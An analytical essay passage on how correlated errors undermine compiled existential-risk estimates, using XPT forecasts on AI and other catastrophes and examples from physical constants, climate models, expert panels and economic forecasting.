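The XPT defined extinction as the human population falling below 5,000, and a catastrophe as more than 10% of humanity dying within five years. The table below gives the median forecasts for 2100. In the rows for a single danger, the experts are those who specialised in that danger.

| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts | Experts' median divided by superforecasters' |
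|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, any cause | 9% | 20% | 2.2 |
| Extinction, any cause | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.13% | 12% | 5.6 |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% | 7.9 |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% | 7.4 |

The gap on AI extinction was wider for earlier dates. For 2050 the medians were 0.03% and 1.1%, a factor of 37, and for 2030 they were 0.0001% and 0.02%, a factor of 200.

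Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that after months of debate, neither group had materially changed the other's views. They think this would be puzzling if people were carefully weighing faint clues about the distant future, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, and do so more freely when they won't soon be embarrassed by the outcome. In support of the second explanation, they found that the people most worried about AI gave particularly extreme long-run forecasts but not short-run ones.

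The same people also overestimated how worried others were about AI in the long run. This may be because they were used to being around people for whom high estimates were normal. But anyone guessing strangers' opinions will lean on their own, so someone who had never met another worried person could also make this mistake.

This habit makes another of the tournament's results harder to interpret. The top fifth of AI experts by reciprocal score had a median estimate of 0.24% for AI extinction by 2100, far below the 3% for AI experts as a whole. Hadshar notes that this would be a reason to trust lower estimates if people who predict others' views well are also more accurate in general. But more than half the participants were superforecasters, whose median was low, so a person with a low estimate could score well by assuming that others were like them. The top fifth also consisted of only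 five people.

Later attempts at persuasion were no more successful. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the Forecasting Research Institute went back to a few participants in May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and most did not want to change their forecasts. In a separate project, the institute brought together 22 people chosen because they disagreed about AI. The concerned side, all experts, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%. The sceptical side, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%.

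Different expectations about how soon advanced AI will arrive account for only a little of the disagreement. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that by 2070 cheap AI systems could fully replace human labour, or had changed the world about as much. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' estimate rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' estimate was still six times the superforecasters', compared with about nine times before.

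### What the gap says about herding

The tournament's participants saw Ord's estimate of 10%, and the median superforecaster still answered 0.38%, which is 26 times lower. This is evidence against one simple explanation of the tables, that a few famous numbers have pulled the estimates of everyone who thinks about the subject toward them.

The published figures may have narrowed the gap between the groups somewhat. If they had moved everyone 36% of the way toward a common value on a logarithmic scale, as far as the wheel of fortune moved people in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment, the eightfold gap on AI extinction would have been about 25-fold without the published figures. The debates also exposed each side to the other's numbers for months. The disagreement that remained despite these pressures is good evidence that many people in the tournament did not simply adopt a figure they had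 read.

The XPT is weaker evidence about how people influence one another elsewhere. A researcher who hears a number from a respected colleague over lunch for several years is under a different kind of pressure from the tournament's participants. Participants who discussed the XPT online described teams of about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, hastily written notes, and replies that took more than a week. In one participant's group, only about a third of the members joined the discussion. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was unusually worried about AI, thought the organisers had spread the debate too thinly over dozens of questions. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

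The gap also shows that at least one of the groups made correlated errors. Everybody answered the same question, so differences in the question can't explain the gap, and chance in who took part can't explain it either. A reader of the announcement noted that the upper end of the 95% interval for the median on total extinction risk was about twice the lower end for superforecasters and about three times for experts. With intervals that narrow, chance would seldom separate the two medians by more than a factor of two, but they differ by a factor of six.

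At least one of the medians must therefore be wrong by a factor of about 2.4 or more, and adding more people of the same kind would not remove the error. We can detect this before the outcome is known only because we can compare the estimates of two groups.

The sixfold gap between the two groups' medians allows a rough calculation of how much shared error matters. Suppose the members of each group share an error, and the two groups' shared errors are unrelated. A sixfold gap would then be typical if each shared error were about half an order of magnitude. If the superforecasters' personal errors were typically one order of magnitude, their 88 estimates would be as informative as about 4 independent ones. If the personal errors were two orders, the equivalent would be about 13. These numbers rest on a single gap, and they are probably too high, because an error common to both groups would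 move both medians equally and leave the gap unchanged.

The team summaries suggest possible sources of shared error. At least seven teams argued that killing nearly everyone would be extremely hard, and several pointed to remote or uncontacted peoples whom an AI would have little reason to hunt down. McCluskey was aware of only a small part of the tournament, so many participants probably reached this argument without hearing it from other teams. If the argument is wrong, perhaps because an AI could make the whole planet uninhabitable, everyone who relied on it gave too low an estimate. McCluskey also found that many superforecasters saw recent progress in AI as more hype. People who follow the same news and remember the same disappointments can reach this view separately.

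Good forecasters do not necessarily give low estimates. In the summer of 2022, Metaculus users put the probability of a global catastrophe at about 30%, compared with the superforecasters' 9% on a similar question in the XPT. Astral Codex Ten suggests this is because Metaculus is popular with people who already worry about existential risk. The superforecasters' low median may likewise reflect who they are as well as their forecasting skill.

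Hadshar compares the tournament's medians for AI with seven earlier estimates of extinction or existential catastrophe from AI. Six of the seven are between 1.4% and 10%. The experts' median of 3% is within that range, and the superforecasters' 0.38% is below it. The seventh estimate is Fodor's, which she gives as 0.0005%. He published 0.05%, so someone probably added a percent sign to the proportion 0.0005. The experts and the published authors could agree because they know more than the superforecasters, or because they come from the same community.

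### Eleven orders of magnitude

The medians don't show how much the members of each group disagreed. In 2026 titotal plotted the individual answers from the institute's public data on a logarithmic scale. Excluding answers of exactly zero, the highest superforecaster estimate for AI extinction by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest.

Such a range rules out simple copying but doesn't prove careful independent thought. Participants reported answers that made no sense, such as a higher probability for an event by 2030 than by 2050, or a forecast that fewer than 100 more people would ever live. Careless answers, like the die rolls of Barnett's exam student, make a group look diverse without adding evidence.

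The AI experts were closer together. Apart from two outliers, their 29 answers were spread fairly evenly from about 1 in 1,000 to near certainty. The 15 generalists who studied existential risk agreed most closely, with no outliers and a range of one or two orders of magnitude. They were also the most likely to appear as authors in a compiled table, so the reason for their agreement matters most.

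Sample size is the easiest explanation to test. A small group usually has a narrower range than a large one, even if its members are no more alike. If answers followed a normal curve on the logarithmic scale, 15 people drawn from the same population as the 88 superforecasters would on average have about 70% of their range, or nearly eight orders of magnitude. The generalists' range was only one or two orders of magnitude, so they were clearly more alike than the superforecasters. But chance may explain much of the difference between the generalists and the AI experts. Two of the 29 AI experts were outliers, and at that rate a group of 15 would contain none about a third of the time.

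Selection could explain a lot of the rest, without anyone in the group having influenced anyone else. If everyone whose estimate was below 0.1% chose other work, the remaining answers could span at most three orders of magnitude, because a probability can't exceed 100%. The superforecasters' very wide range comes mainly from very small numbers, which selection would remove.

Shared knowledge does not seem to explain the generalists' agreement, though they had presumably spent more time on the subject than most participants. Their agreement disappeared when the question was about extinction from AI by 2030. Knowledge of current systems should help most with the near future, so if knowledge were the cause, we would expect more agreement about 2030 than about 2100.

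The pattern fits shared influence only slightly better than shared knowledge. Well-known estimates of the risk from AI, such as Ord's and Carlsmith's, cover fifty or a hundred years, so people who rely on them have a common reference point for 2100 but not for 2030. However, AI experts and superforecasters also disagreed more about 2030 than about 2100, even though the superforecasters largely ignored those estimates. Part of the reason may be that near-term probabilities are tiny, and people who all think something is practically impossible can give any figure from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a trillion.

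Selection and influence could also have worked together. The tournament recorded forecasts before its debates, but participants had already begun their careers by then, so its data cannot separate the two effects.

The results for the smaller groups in titotal's analysis also warrant caution. He found that the nuclear experts' median forecast for extinction by nuclear war was 3%, whereas readers of the announcement quote 0.55% from the institute's results. He also counted 14 nuclear experts, two more than the official sample. In groups this small, changing who counts as an expert can shift the median by a factor of several.

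### Worry about every hazard

Participants who gave high estimates for one danger tended to give high estimates for others. The Forecasting Research Institute found that participants who were more worried about AI were also, on average, more worried about biological risks and nuclear weapons. In 2023, the economist Matt Clancy pointed out that the pattern extends to natural catastrophes and treated it as a sign of correlated pessimism.

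Someone who expects powerful AI soon has good reason to be more afraid of engineered pandemics and nuclear war, because AI could help people design pathogens or could destabilise military planning. A correlation between these fears could therefore come from sensible reasoning. Natural catastrophes are a more telling case, because AI does not make an asteroid more likely to hit the Earth. If people who are worried about AI also give higher figures for asteroids and volcanoes, something more general is probably affecting both answers.

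A pessimistic disposition is one possible explanation. A commenter on the announcement suggested that personality plays a part, and that people who agree to spend months debating existential risk are unusually open to strange ideas. This is only a guess, because nobody gave the participants a personality test.

Causes other than gloom could produce the same pattern. Some people rarely give a probability below 0.1% on any subject, so their estimates would be high for both AI and asteroids even if they were not gloomy. The institute's public survey showed how much the way a question is asked can affect such estimates. People may also disagree about how fragile humanity is. Someone who thinks a few thousand survivors could hold out through almost anything will give lower figures for every hazard than someone who doubts this. That disagreement is about the world, and one side may have good evidence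 for its view.

Under any of these explanations, if an author tends to overestimate everything, that author's ten rows in a table share an error, and one plausible-looking row is no reason to trust the others.

General pessimism does not explain every gap, though. If Ord were just more pessimistic than the superforecasters, his estimates should exceed theirs by a similar factor for each danger. His estimate is about 330 times theirs for engineered pandemics and 26 times theirs for AI, but only 2.3 times for natural risks and 1.4 times for nuclear war. His estimates cover a broader outcome (existential catastrophe) and a longer period (up to 2120), but these differences would hardly affect pandemics so much more than nuclear war. Ord and the superforecasters put AI, nuclear and natural risks in the same order, but they disagree about the ratios, although Hadshar writes that they agree. Ord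 considers AI 100 times as dangerous as nuclear war, while the superforecasters consider it 5 times as dangerous. Ord differs from them mainly about new technologies, which suggests that particular arguments matter more here than temperament.

### Questions with known answers

Some of the tournament's shorter-run questions now have known answers, so they can reveal errors that both groups made, which the gap between the groups could not. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, released in September 2025, covers 38 questions, out of 172, that had resolved by the middle of that year.

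Both groups underestimated progress in AI. The table, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, gives the average probability each group assigned to what happened. MATH contains competition mathematics problems, MMLU contains multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects, and QuALITY contains questions about long texts.

| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
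|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups also erred in the same direction on climate technology, this time by overestimating progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines removed 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the median forecast was 320,000 tonnes among superforecasters and 600,000 among experts.

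We can observe these correlated errors directly instead of inferring them from friendships or citations. Both groups were too low on all four AI results and too optimistic on both climate results. If the direction of each group's errors were random, the groups would match on all six results only once in 64 times. That figure overstates the evidence, because the institute singled out these results for being surprising and the four AI results all reflect the same rapid progress. The six results are closer to two separate tests, and two matches would happen by chance a quarter of the time.

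A shared miss also doesn't prove that anyone copied. When the world changes in a way that few people foresaw, careful forecasters who have never met will err in the same direction, and their agreement will mislead readers just as it would if they had copied each other. Superforecasters and experts have different training, and few of the superforecasters had ties to effective altruism, yet agreement between the two groups would have falsely reassured readers about AI progress. Both groups had benchmark scores and published trends to work from and looked only two or three years ahead, but they still erred in the same direction. Anyone estimating the risk of extinction by 2100 has far less evidence to work from.

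The AI results are weaker evidence for the experts' higher estimates of extinction than they appear. Experts gave each of the four outcomes between two and four times the probability that superforecasters did. Multiplied together, these ratios favour the experts by about 65 to 1, but multiplying them treats the results as independent. The results are so closely related that this counts much of the same evidence four times. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Among individual participants, the institute found no meaningful correlation between accuracy on these questions and estimates of any long-run risk.

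The median of the participants' forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual's by about one standard deviation of individual scores, which is evidence for independence. If everyone had made identical errors, the median would have been no more accurate than any individual, so a good part of each person's error must have been their own. However, there was no evidence that the median did better than simply extending existing trends, and most individuals did worse than a rule that assumed no change.

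The Forecasting Research Institute has since started a monthly panel called LEAP, which surveys AI scientists, economists, other specialists and skilled forecasters. Its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) again reports low median forecasts for AI benchmarks, and says recent results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Panellists still disagree widely. On one hard programming benchmark, a quarter of the superforecasters expected an accuracy of at least 60% by 2030. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in a survey that spring, both groups expected more impact from AI than they had nine months earlier. This shift is consistent with both groups having made the same mistake and correcting it in response to the same news.

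Not every group of forecasters makes the XPT's error about benchmarks. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* looks back at a survey of predictions for 2025, in which the combined forecast was about right on benchmarks, too low on the growth of AI companies' revenue, and too high on public attention to AI. Those forecasters looked only a year ahead, though, and people who volunteer for such a survey probably follow AI closely.

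More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%, so the result will favour the experts by nine to one if he has, and the superforecasters by less than 1.1 to 1 if he hasn't.

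## Fields where expert agreement could be checked against the answer

The tournament's resolved questions cover 38 outcomes over about three years. Other fields have much longer records of several experts estimating the same quantity before somebody found the answer or a far better estimate. These records show how often experts agreed but were wrong, and in some cases researchers have calculated the correlation between the experts' errors.

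### Physical constants

Physicists report a standard error with each constant they measure. If they judge their errors well and the errors follow a normal curve, a later and much more precise measurement should fall more than 2.3 standard errors from the earlier one only 2% of the time. Henrion and Fischhoff (1986), in *Assessing uncertainty in physical constants*, calculated how often this actually happened, which they called the surprise index. According to an Overcoming Bias blog post, the index was 7% for 306 estimates of particle properties and ranged from 7% to 57% in seven smaller sets, with a median of 14%. *The Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise* (Hammitt and Shlyakhter, 1999) gives the range as about 10% to 40%. On either account, physicists regularly underestimated their errors.

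A high surprise index doesn't prove that errors were correlated. Laboratories that each underestimate their own errors will produce surprises even if those errors are unrelated, and averaging their results would still reduce the error. Measurements of the speed of light are clearer evidence of correlation because their errors all went the same way.

*Escape from Zanzibar* (Isaac, 2022) lists measurements of the speed of light from before and after physicists discovered the mistake. The table compares some of them with the modern value of 299,792.458 kilometres per second.

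| Measurement | Value and stated error (km/s) | Difference from modern value |
|---|---|---|
| Michelson, Pease and Pearson, 1935 | 299,774 ± 6 | −18.5 |
| Anderson, 1937 | 299,771 ± 15 | −21.5 |
| Hüttel, 1940 | 299,771 ± 10 | −21.5 |
| Anderson, 1941 | 299,776 ± 14 | −16.5 |
| Birge's recommended value, 1941 | 299,776 ± 4 | −16.5 |
| Essen, 1947 | 299,793 ± 9 | +0.5 |
| Aslakson, 1949 | 299,792.4 ± 2.4 | −0.1 |
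| Bergstrand, 1950 | 299,792.7 ± 0.25 | +0.2 |

Individually, the first four measurements were not especially bad. Three missed the true value by 1.2 to 2.1 times their stated error, and the other by about three times. But all four were too low, and although they were within 5 km/s of one another, their average was 19 km/s below the true value.

The larger failure came when Raymond Birge, a physicist at Berkeley, combined eight results into a recommended value. He gave more weight to the more precise results and stated an error of only 4 km/s, which would have been reasonable if the eight errors were unrelated. His value was off by four times that amount. Birge later observed that the eight results came from six investigators using four methods, and that they agreed about twice as closely as their stated errors implied.

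The recommended value for the speed of light had become less accurate as more measurements were included. Bokulich and Bocchi report in *Kuhn’s ‘5th Law of Thermodynamics’* that in 1929 Birge recommended 299,796 ± 4 km/s, based on a single measurement by Albert Michelson. That value was within one stated error of the modern one. Birge also averaged five results from before 1907 and got 299,873 km/s. Those five were consistent with one another too, but their average was about 80 km/s too high.

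### How honest measurements agree on a wrong value

Estimates can share an error when they rely on the same inputs or corrections. Robert Millikan's 1912 oil-drop experiment, which measured the charge of the electron, used a faulty value for the viscosity of air. Henrion and Fischhoff note that his result was found 15 years later to be wrong by three standard deviations. Many other constants are calculated from the electron's charge, so the error spread to them.

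Even a sound correction can make two results less independent. Anderson in 1937 and Hüttel in 1940 published values for the speed of light of 299,764 and 299,768 km/s. At Birge's suggestion, physicists later adjusted both for the effect of air on a light signal, and both became 299,771. If the correction had been wrong, it would have introduced an error into both results while making them appear to confirm each other exactly.

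Experimenters can also stop looking for errors too soon. Bokulich and Bocchi recount how the physicist Ernest Lawrence explained this to Birge. A new precision experiment usually has many faults at first, and its early results are far from the accepted value. The experimenter finds and fixes one fault after another, then stops when the result comes close to that value.

For example, suppose the true value of a quantity is 100 but everyone believes it is 90. An experimenter's apparatus has four faults, each of which lowers the reading by 10, so her first result is 60. After fixing three faults she gets the expected 90 and publishes, with the fourth still in place. A second experimenter fixes every fault and gets 100. That result looks wrong, so he keeps looking for errors and may eventually find a doubtful correction that lowers it. Both experimenters have made their results depend on the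 accepted value, though neither copied a number or behaved dishonestly.

If knowing the expected answer pulls results toward it, laboratories that don't know it should disagree more than those that do. Bailey (2016), in *Not Normal*, provides a rough test. He compared pairs of measurements of the same quantity, using 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities, and counted how often two results differed by more than twice their combined standard error. If the error estimates were accurate and the errors followed a normal curve, 4.6% of pairs would differ by that much. The share was 16% in both particle and nuclear physics, where experimenters usually know roughly what to expect, and 35% in comparisons between laboratories that measured the same sample without knowing the expected value or one another's results.

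We would expect this difference if knowing the accepted value draws results together. But it could also arise because the blind comparisons included commercial laboratories and different kinds of measurement, such as tests for genetic contamination of food, whose error estimates may be worse. For the subset of these comparisons in which national laboratories measured important standards, Bailey reports a figure of 23%, still higher than in particle physics. His method can't detect an error that all the laboratories share, because such an error cancels out when one result is subtracted from another.

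Wartime radar helped expose the error in the official value for the speed of light. Engineers on Oboe, a British system for guiding bombers, calculated distances from the travel time of radio signals and found that the official value gave systematically wrong distances. Carl Aslakson found a similar discrepancy in an American system when he compared its distances with ground surveys. He checked his equipment and calculations for other causes before he worked backwards to a new value.

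Physicists now also guard against stopping their checks early by hiding the answer from themselves. In a measurement of the muon, a particle similar to the electron, an outsider slightly changed the rate of the experiment's clock and kept the size of the change secret. Six groups then analysed the data, each with a further hidden shift, so no group could tell whether a correction was moving its result toward the expected one. They removed these further shifts only after finishing their analyses, and learned the clock's true rate only after deciding to publish.

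### The range for climate sensitivity

Climate sensitivity is the long-run warming that would follow a doubling of atmospheric carbon dioxide. In 1979 a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences, chaired by the meteorologist Jule Charney, estimated it at 1.5 to 4.5°C. The panel had only a handful of model calculations and widened their range using its own judgement. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, gave the same range in 1990, 1995 and 2001.

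Jeroen van der Sluijs and colleagues examined this persistence in *Anchoring Devices in Science for Policy* (1998). They pointed out that the range had stayed the same through two decades of great change in climate science, and described how scientists kept the numbers by adapting what the numbers meant. The range helped modellers, scientific assessors and policymakers work together, although they did not all understand it the same way. Lahn, in *Boundary Objects*, calls their study an analysis of a particularly stable "boundary object", a concept that different groups can share while using it for their own purposes.

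This anchoring differs from the kind in the wheel of fortune experiment. In van der Sluijs and colleagues' account, a group has reasons to keep a number, because changing it would unsettle people who rely on it and would need a strong justification. Both kinds of anchoring can operate at once. Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues (2007) warned in *The Limits of Consensus* that the IPCC's emphasis on consensus had anchored policymakers on the expected outcomes, when they also needed to understand the more extreme possibilities that a consensus might leave out.

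But the old range was a reasonable guide. In 2020 Steven Sherwood and colleagues combined evidence from physical processes in today's climate, from warming since the nineteenth century and from climates in the distant past. They gave a two-thirds chance that sensitivity lies between 2.6 and 3.9°C. The IPCC's 2021 report put the likely range at 2.5 to 4°C. Both ranges fall within Charney's and are centred close to the 3°C his panel thought most likely. A figure can therefore be about right even if it has lasted partly because people are reluctant to change it.

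Later estimates support the original range less strongly than a direct measurement would. Nobody has yet observed the full warming from doubled carbon dioxide, and everyone who made the later estimates knew the original range. That range was also wide, with its upper end three times its lower end, so later estimates could fall inside it more easily.

Physics also limited how far wrong Charney's panel could go. Without any feedbacks, such as extra water vapour in warmer air, doubled carbon dioxide would warm the planet by a little over 1°C. The panel had to judge how much feedbacks would change that figure. Existential risk estimates have no comparable starting point. The climate case shows that a persistent estimate can be sound, but the evidence that it was sound came from later climate research, not from its persistence.

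### Climate models with common ancestors

Climate models are computer programs that simulate the atmosphere, oceans and land. Dozens of research centres run them, and reports often average their results, giving each model equal weight. Researchers can check how independent the models are by reading their code or comparing their results.

*Climate model genealogy* (Masson and Knutti, 2011) compared models' patterns of temperature and rainfall in control simulations, which leave out changes such as rising carbon dioxide, and grouped the models by similarity into something like a family tree. Models from the same institution were close together, as were successive versions of one model and models from different institutions that shared an atmospheric component. A follow-up, *Climate model genealogy: Generation CMIP5 and how we got there* (Knutti, Masson and Gettelman, 2013), found that most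 models in the next generation were strongly tied to their predecessors, and that some also shared ideas and code with other models.

The same follow-up found that the new generation matched observations better than the old one. Models inherit what their predecessors got right as well as their mistakes, so these models had some shared information and some shared error. Researchers could tell that the shared part was improving because they could compare it with observations.

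In *On the Effective Number of Climate Models* (2011), Christopher Pennell and Thomas Reichler compared 24 models' errors in simulating twentieth-century climate and concluded that the models were worth roughly 7.5 to 9 independent ones. Models from the same centre explained only part of the overlap, because there were similarities across the whole set. If errors are equally correlated, an average correlation of 0.07 to 0.10, which would look negligible for any one pair, is enough to reduce 24 estimates to that number.

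Later work tries to correct for this with weights. In a scheme that Reto Knutti and colleagues published in 2017, the weight of model *i* is proportional to

exp(−*D*ᵢ²/σ_D²) / [1 + Σ exp(−*S*ᵢⱼ²/σ_S²)],

where the sum covers all the other models *j*. *D*ᵢ measures how far model *i* is from observations, so the top of the fraction rewards accuracy. *S*ᵢⱼ measures how far model *i* is from model *j*. An identical model has a distance of zero and adds 1 to the bottom of the fraction, while a very different model adds almost nothing. Two identical models therefore get half the weight each, and eight identical models get an eighth each. The two σ terms set how close counts as close, and researchers have to choose them.

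In 2020, Lukas Brunner and colleagues weighted 33 newer climate models by how independent they were of one another and how well they reproduced past climate. For a future with very high emissions, the weights lowered the average projected warming by the end of the century from 4.1 to 3.7°C. Because the weights reflect both factors, this reduction isn't purely a correction for dependence.

Two climate models may resemble each other because they share code or because both are close to reality, and it would be a mistake to penalise them for being accurate. Climate researchers can partly tell these cases apart because each model produces maps with thousands of values, and two separate teams would be unlikely to make the same peculiar errors. This would be much harder for existential risk estimates. An author usually publishes fewer than a dozen probabilities, often round ones, so a match between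 two authors is much weaker evidence about where their figures came from.

### Expert panels with test questions

Engineers who ask a panel of experts to estimate an uncertain quantity sometimes add test questions whose true answers they can check. In *Expert Aggregation with Dependence*, Kallen and Cooke (2002) used records that researchers at Delft University of Technology had collected from 28 such panels, on subjects including toxic gases, water pollution and office rents. For each test question, Kallen and Cooke noted whether each expert's central estimate was above or below the true value.

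If the experts were independent, the chance that they all erred in the same direction could be calculated from how often each one was too high or too low. Kallen and Cooke compared the actual patterns of errors with those from simulated panels of independent experts. They rejected independence at the 5% significance level in 12 of the 26 panels with results. They thought this "may be a weaker indication of dependence than many would have expected".

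But the number of test questions seems to explain much of this result. Kallen and Cooke noticed that the panels where they rejected independence tended to have more questions, and the pattern in their data is striking:

| Test questions | Panels | Panels where they rejected independence |
|---|---|---|
| 15 or more | 12 | 11 |
| Fewer than 15 | 14 | 1 |

With eight or ten questions, a test can easily miss even a substantial correlation, so the result for short panels is closer to inconclusive than to evidence of independence. The panels also differed in subject and in how the researchers chose the experts, so length may not fully explain the results.

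Dependence was strong in a panel of eight experts who estimated quantities related to how radioactive material spreads through the air after a nuclear accident. The average correlation between experts was 0.55, which by the formula for effective number makes their eight opinions equivalent to about 1.6 independent ones. All eight erred in the same direction on 10 of the 23 test questions. Given how often each expert was too high or too low, independent experts would be expected to do this on fewer than one question. Dependence was weaker among five investment managers who predicted Dutch office rents. Their average correlation was 0.32, which makes the five equivalent to about 2.2 independent forecasters.

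Even these figures leave out one kind of shared error. Each of the eight nuclear experts underestimated the true value on more than half the questions. Kallen and Cooke's test treats each expert's tendency to underestimate as separate and looks only for dependence beyond it. If the experts had all learned to underestimate from the same textbooks, the test wouldn't count that as dependence. A group of existential risk estimators who were all pessimistic for a common reason could also pass such a test.

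Knowing the correlation didn't guarantee a better combined answer. Kallen and Cooke tried a method that adjusts for dependence by assuming the same correlation between every pair of experts. They scored each combination on calibration, which measures how well stated probabilities match what happens. Higher scores are better. For the nuclear panel, the adjusted combination scored 0.0001, compared with 0.15 for equal weights and 0.36 for weights based on each expert's performance on the test questions. For the office rents, it scored 0.02, compared with 0.12 for equal weights. Kallen and Cooke suggested that other ways of modelling the dependence might work better.

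### Economic and energy forecasts

Economic forecasters have made predictions every quarter for decades, so researchers can measure the correlation between their errors more reliably. Diebold and colleagues found correlations above 0.5 in a survey of American forecasters. With correlations that high, the average of any number of forecasts is worth fewer than two independent ones.

A reader's comment under the Overcoming Bias post cites a Wall Street Journal survey in which economists put an average probability of 64% on growth over the coming year being within half a percentage point of their own forecast. That implies a typical error of about 0.55 points. If fifty such forecasters made independent errors, their average would typically miss by less than 0.1 points. According to the commenter, the average year-ahead forecast had missed by more than 1 point.

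We can use Barron and colleagues' formula to turn this into an approximate correlation. If the fifty forecasts typically differ from their average by half a point, and the average typically misses by one point, the correlation is 0.8. We assumed the half point, but the correlation would be high for any spread much smaller than the error of the average.

Economic forecasters use the same official statistics, and an oil shock or banking crisis after they make their forecasts affects all their errors at once. In 2001 Prakash Loungani, an economist at the International Monetary Fund, compared average forecasts with actual outcomes in many countries during the 1990s. The forecasts had predicted only 2 of 60 recessions by the year before they happened. The 58 misses seem to reflect a shared habit of expecting growth to continue more than separate mistakes, and adding more forecasters with the same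 habit would not have helped.

Energy forecasters have underestimated their errors more than scientists measuring physical quantities have. Hammitt and Shlyakhter describe nearly 400 projections of American energy demand in 1990, which the US Department of Energy published in 1983, 1985 and 1987. Each had an upper and a lower value. If those values are one standard deviation from the central forecast, a model of the errors implies that almost half of outcomes fell more than two standard deviations away. The same kind of model gives about a quarter for physical measurements, and a normal distribution gives 5%. The 1987 projections were generally more accurate than those from 1983, but their ranges were also narrower, so they were just as overconfident.

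Weather forecasters are an exception, since their stated chances of rain match how often it rains. Hammitt and Shlyakhter attribute this to quick feedback and experience with many similar events. Even economists get feedback so slowly that weighting their forecasts by past errors and correlations often fails to beat a plain average, which statisticians call the forecast combination puzzle.

### What carries over to existential risk

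Estimates made by different methods are not necessarily independent. Birge's eight results for the speed of light came from four methods, and they still erred in the same direction. A table that combines the doomsday argument, a conference survey and a model of nuclear war is more varied than a table of three surveys, but its authors could have adjusted all three estimates toward what they thought was a sensible answer.

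Lawrence's account of stopping early probably applies more strongly to existential risk than to physics. An author who multiplies several guessed probabilities and gets 70%, or one in a billion, may go back over the guesses. If the next attempt gives 8%, close to what respected colleagues have published, the author has less reason to check again. An experimenter has to find a physical fault to justify each change, whereas an author can change a guess by a factor of three with little justification. Authors could reduce the problem by writing down their inputs before calculating the result and publishing their first answer along with the final one.

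The correlation among existential risk estimates could be outside the range found in these fields. It might be higher because estimators have never had to give up a shared mistake after seeing the outcome, or lower because people answering such hard questions may make large individual errors that obscure what their estimates have in common.

Existential risk researchers could borrow the method of test questions by asking the people whose estimates appear in tables to answer 20 or 30 questions about pathogens, nuclear accidents or AI progress that would resolve within a few years. Anyone could then calculate how strongly their errors were correlated. The tournament's resolved questions already provide some of this data. The results would still be indirect evidence of whether their existential risk estimates are independent, since two people might share a mistaken view of how fast AI will improve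 but disagree about whether civilisation could survive a pandemic.

Someone compiling existential risk estimates can also inspect some of them the way climate researchers inspect code. The nuclear models of Barrett and Denkenberger have stated inputs and structure, so the person compiling the estimates can find the parts they share and reduce their weight. Most other estimates consist of only a number and perhaps a few sentences of explanation. With neither a model to examine nor a record of past errors, any weights for those would depend on a guess about how people reached their figures.
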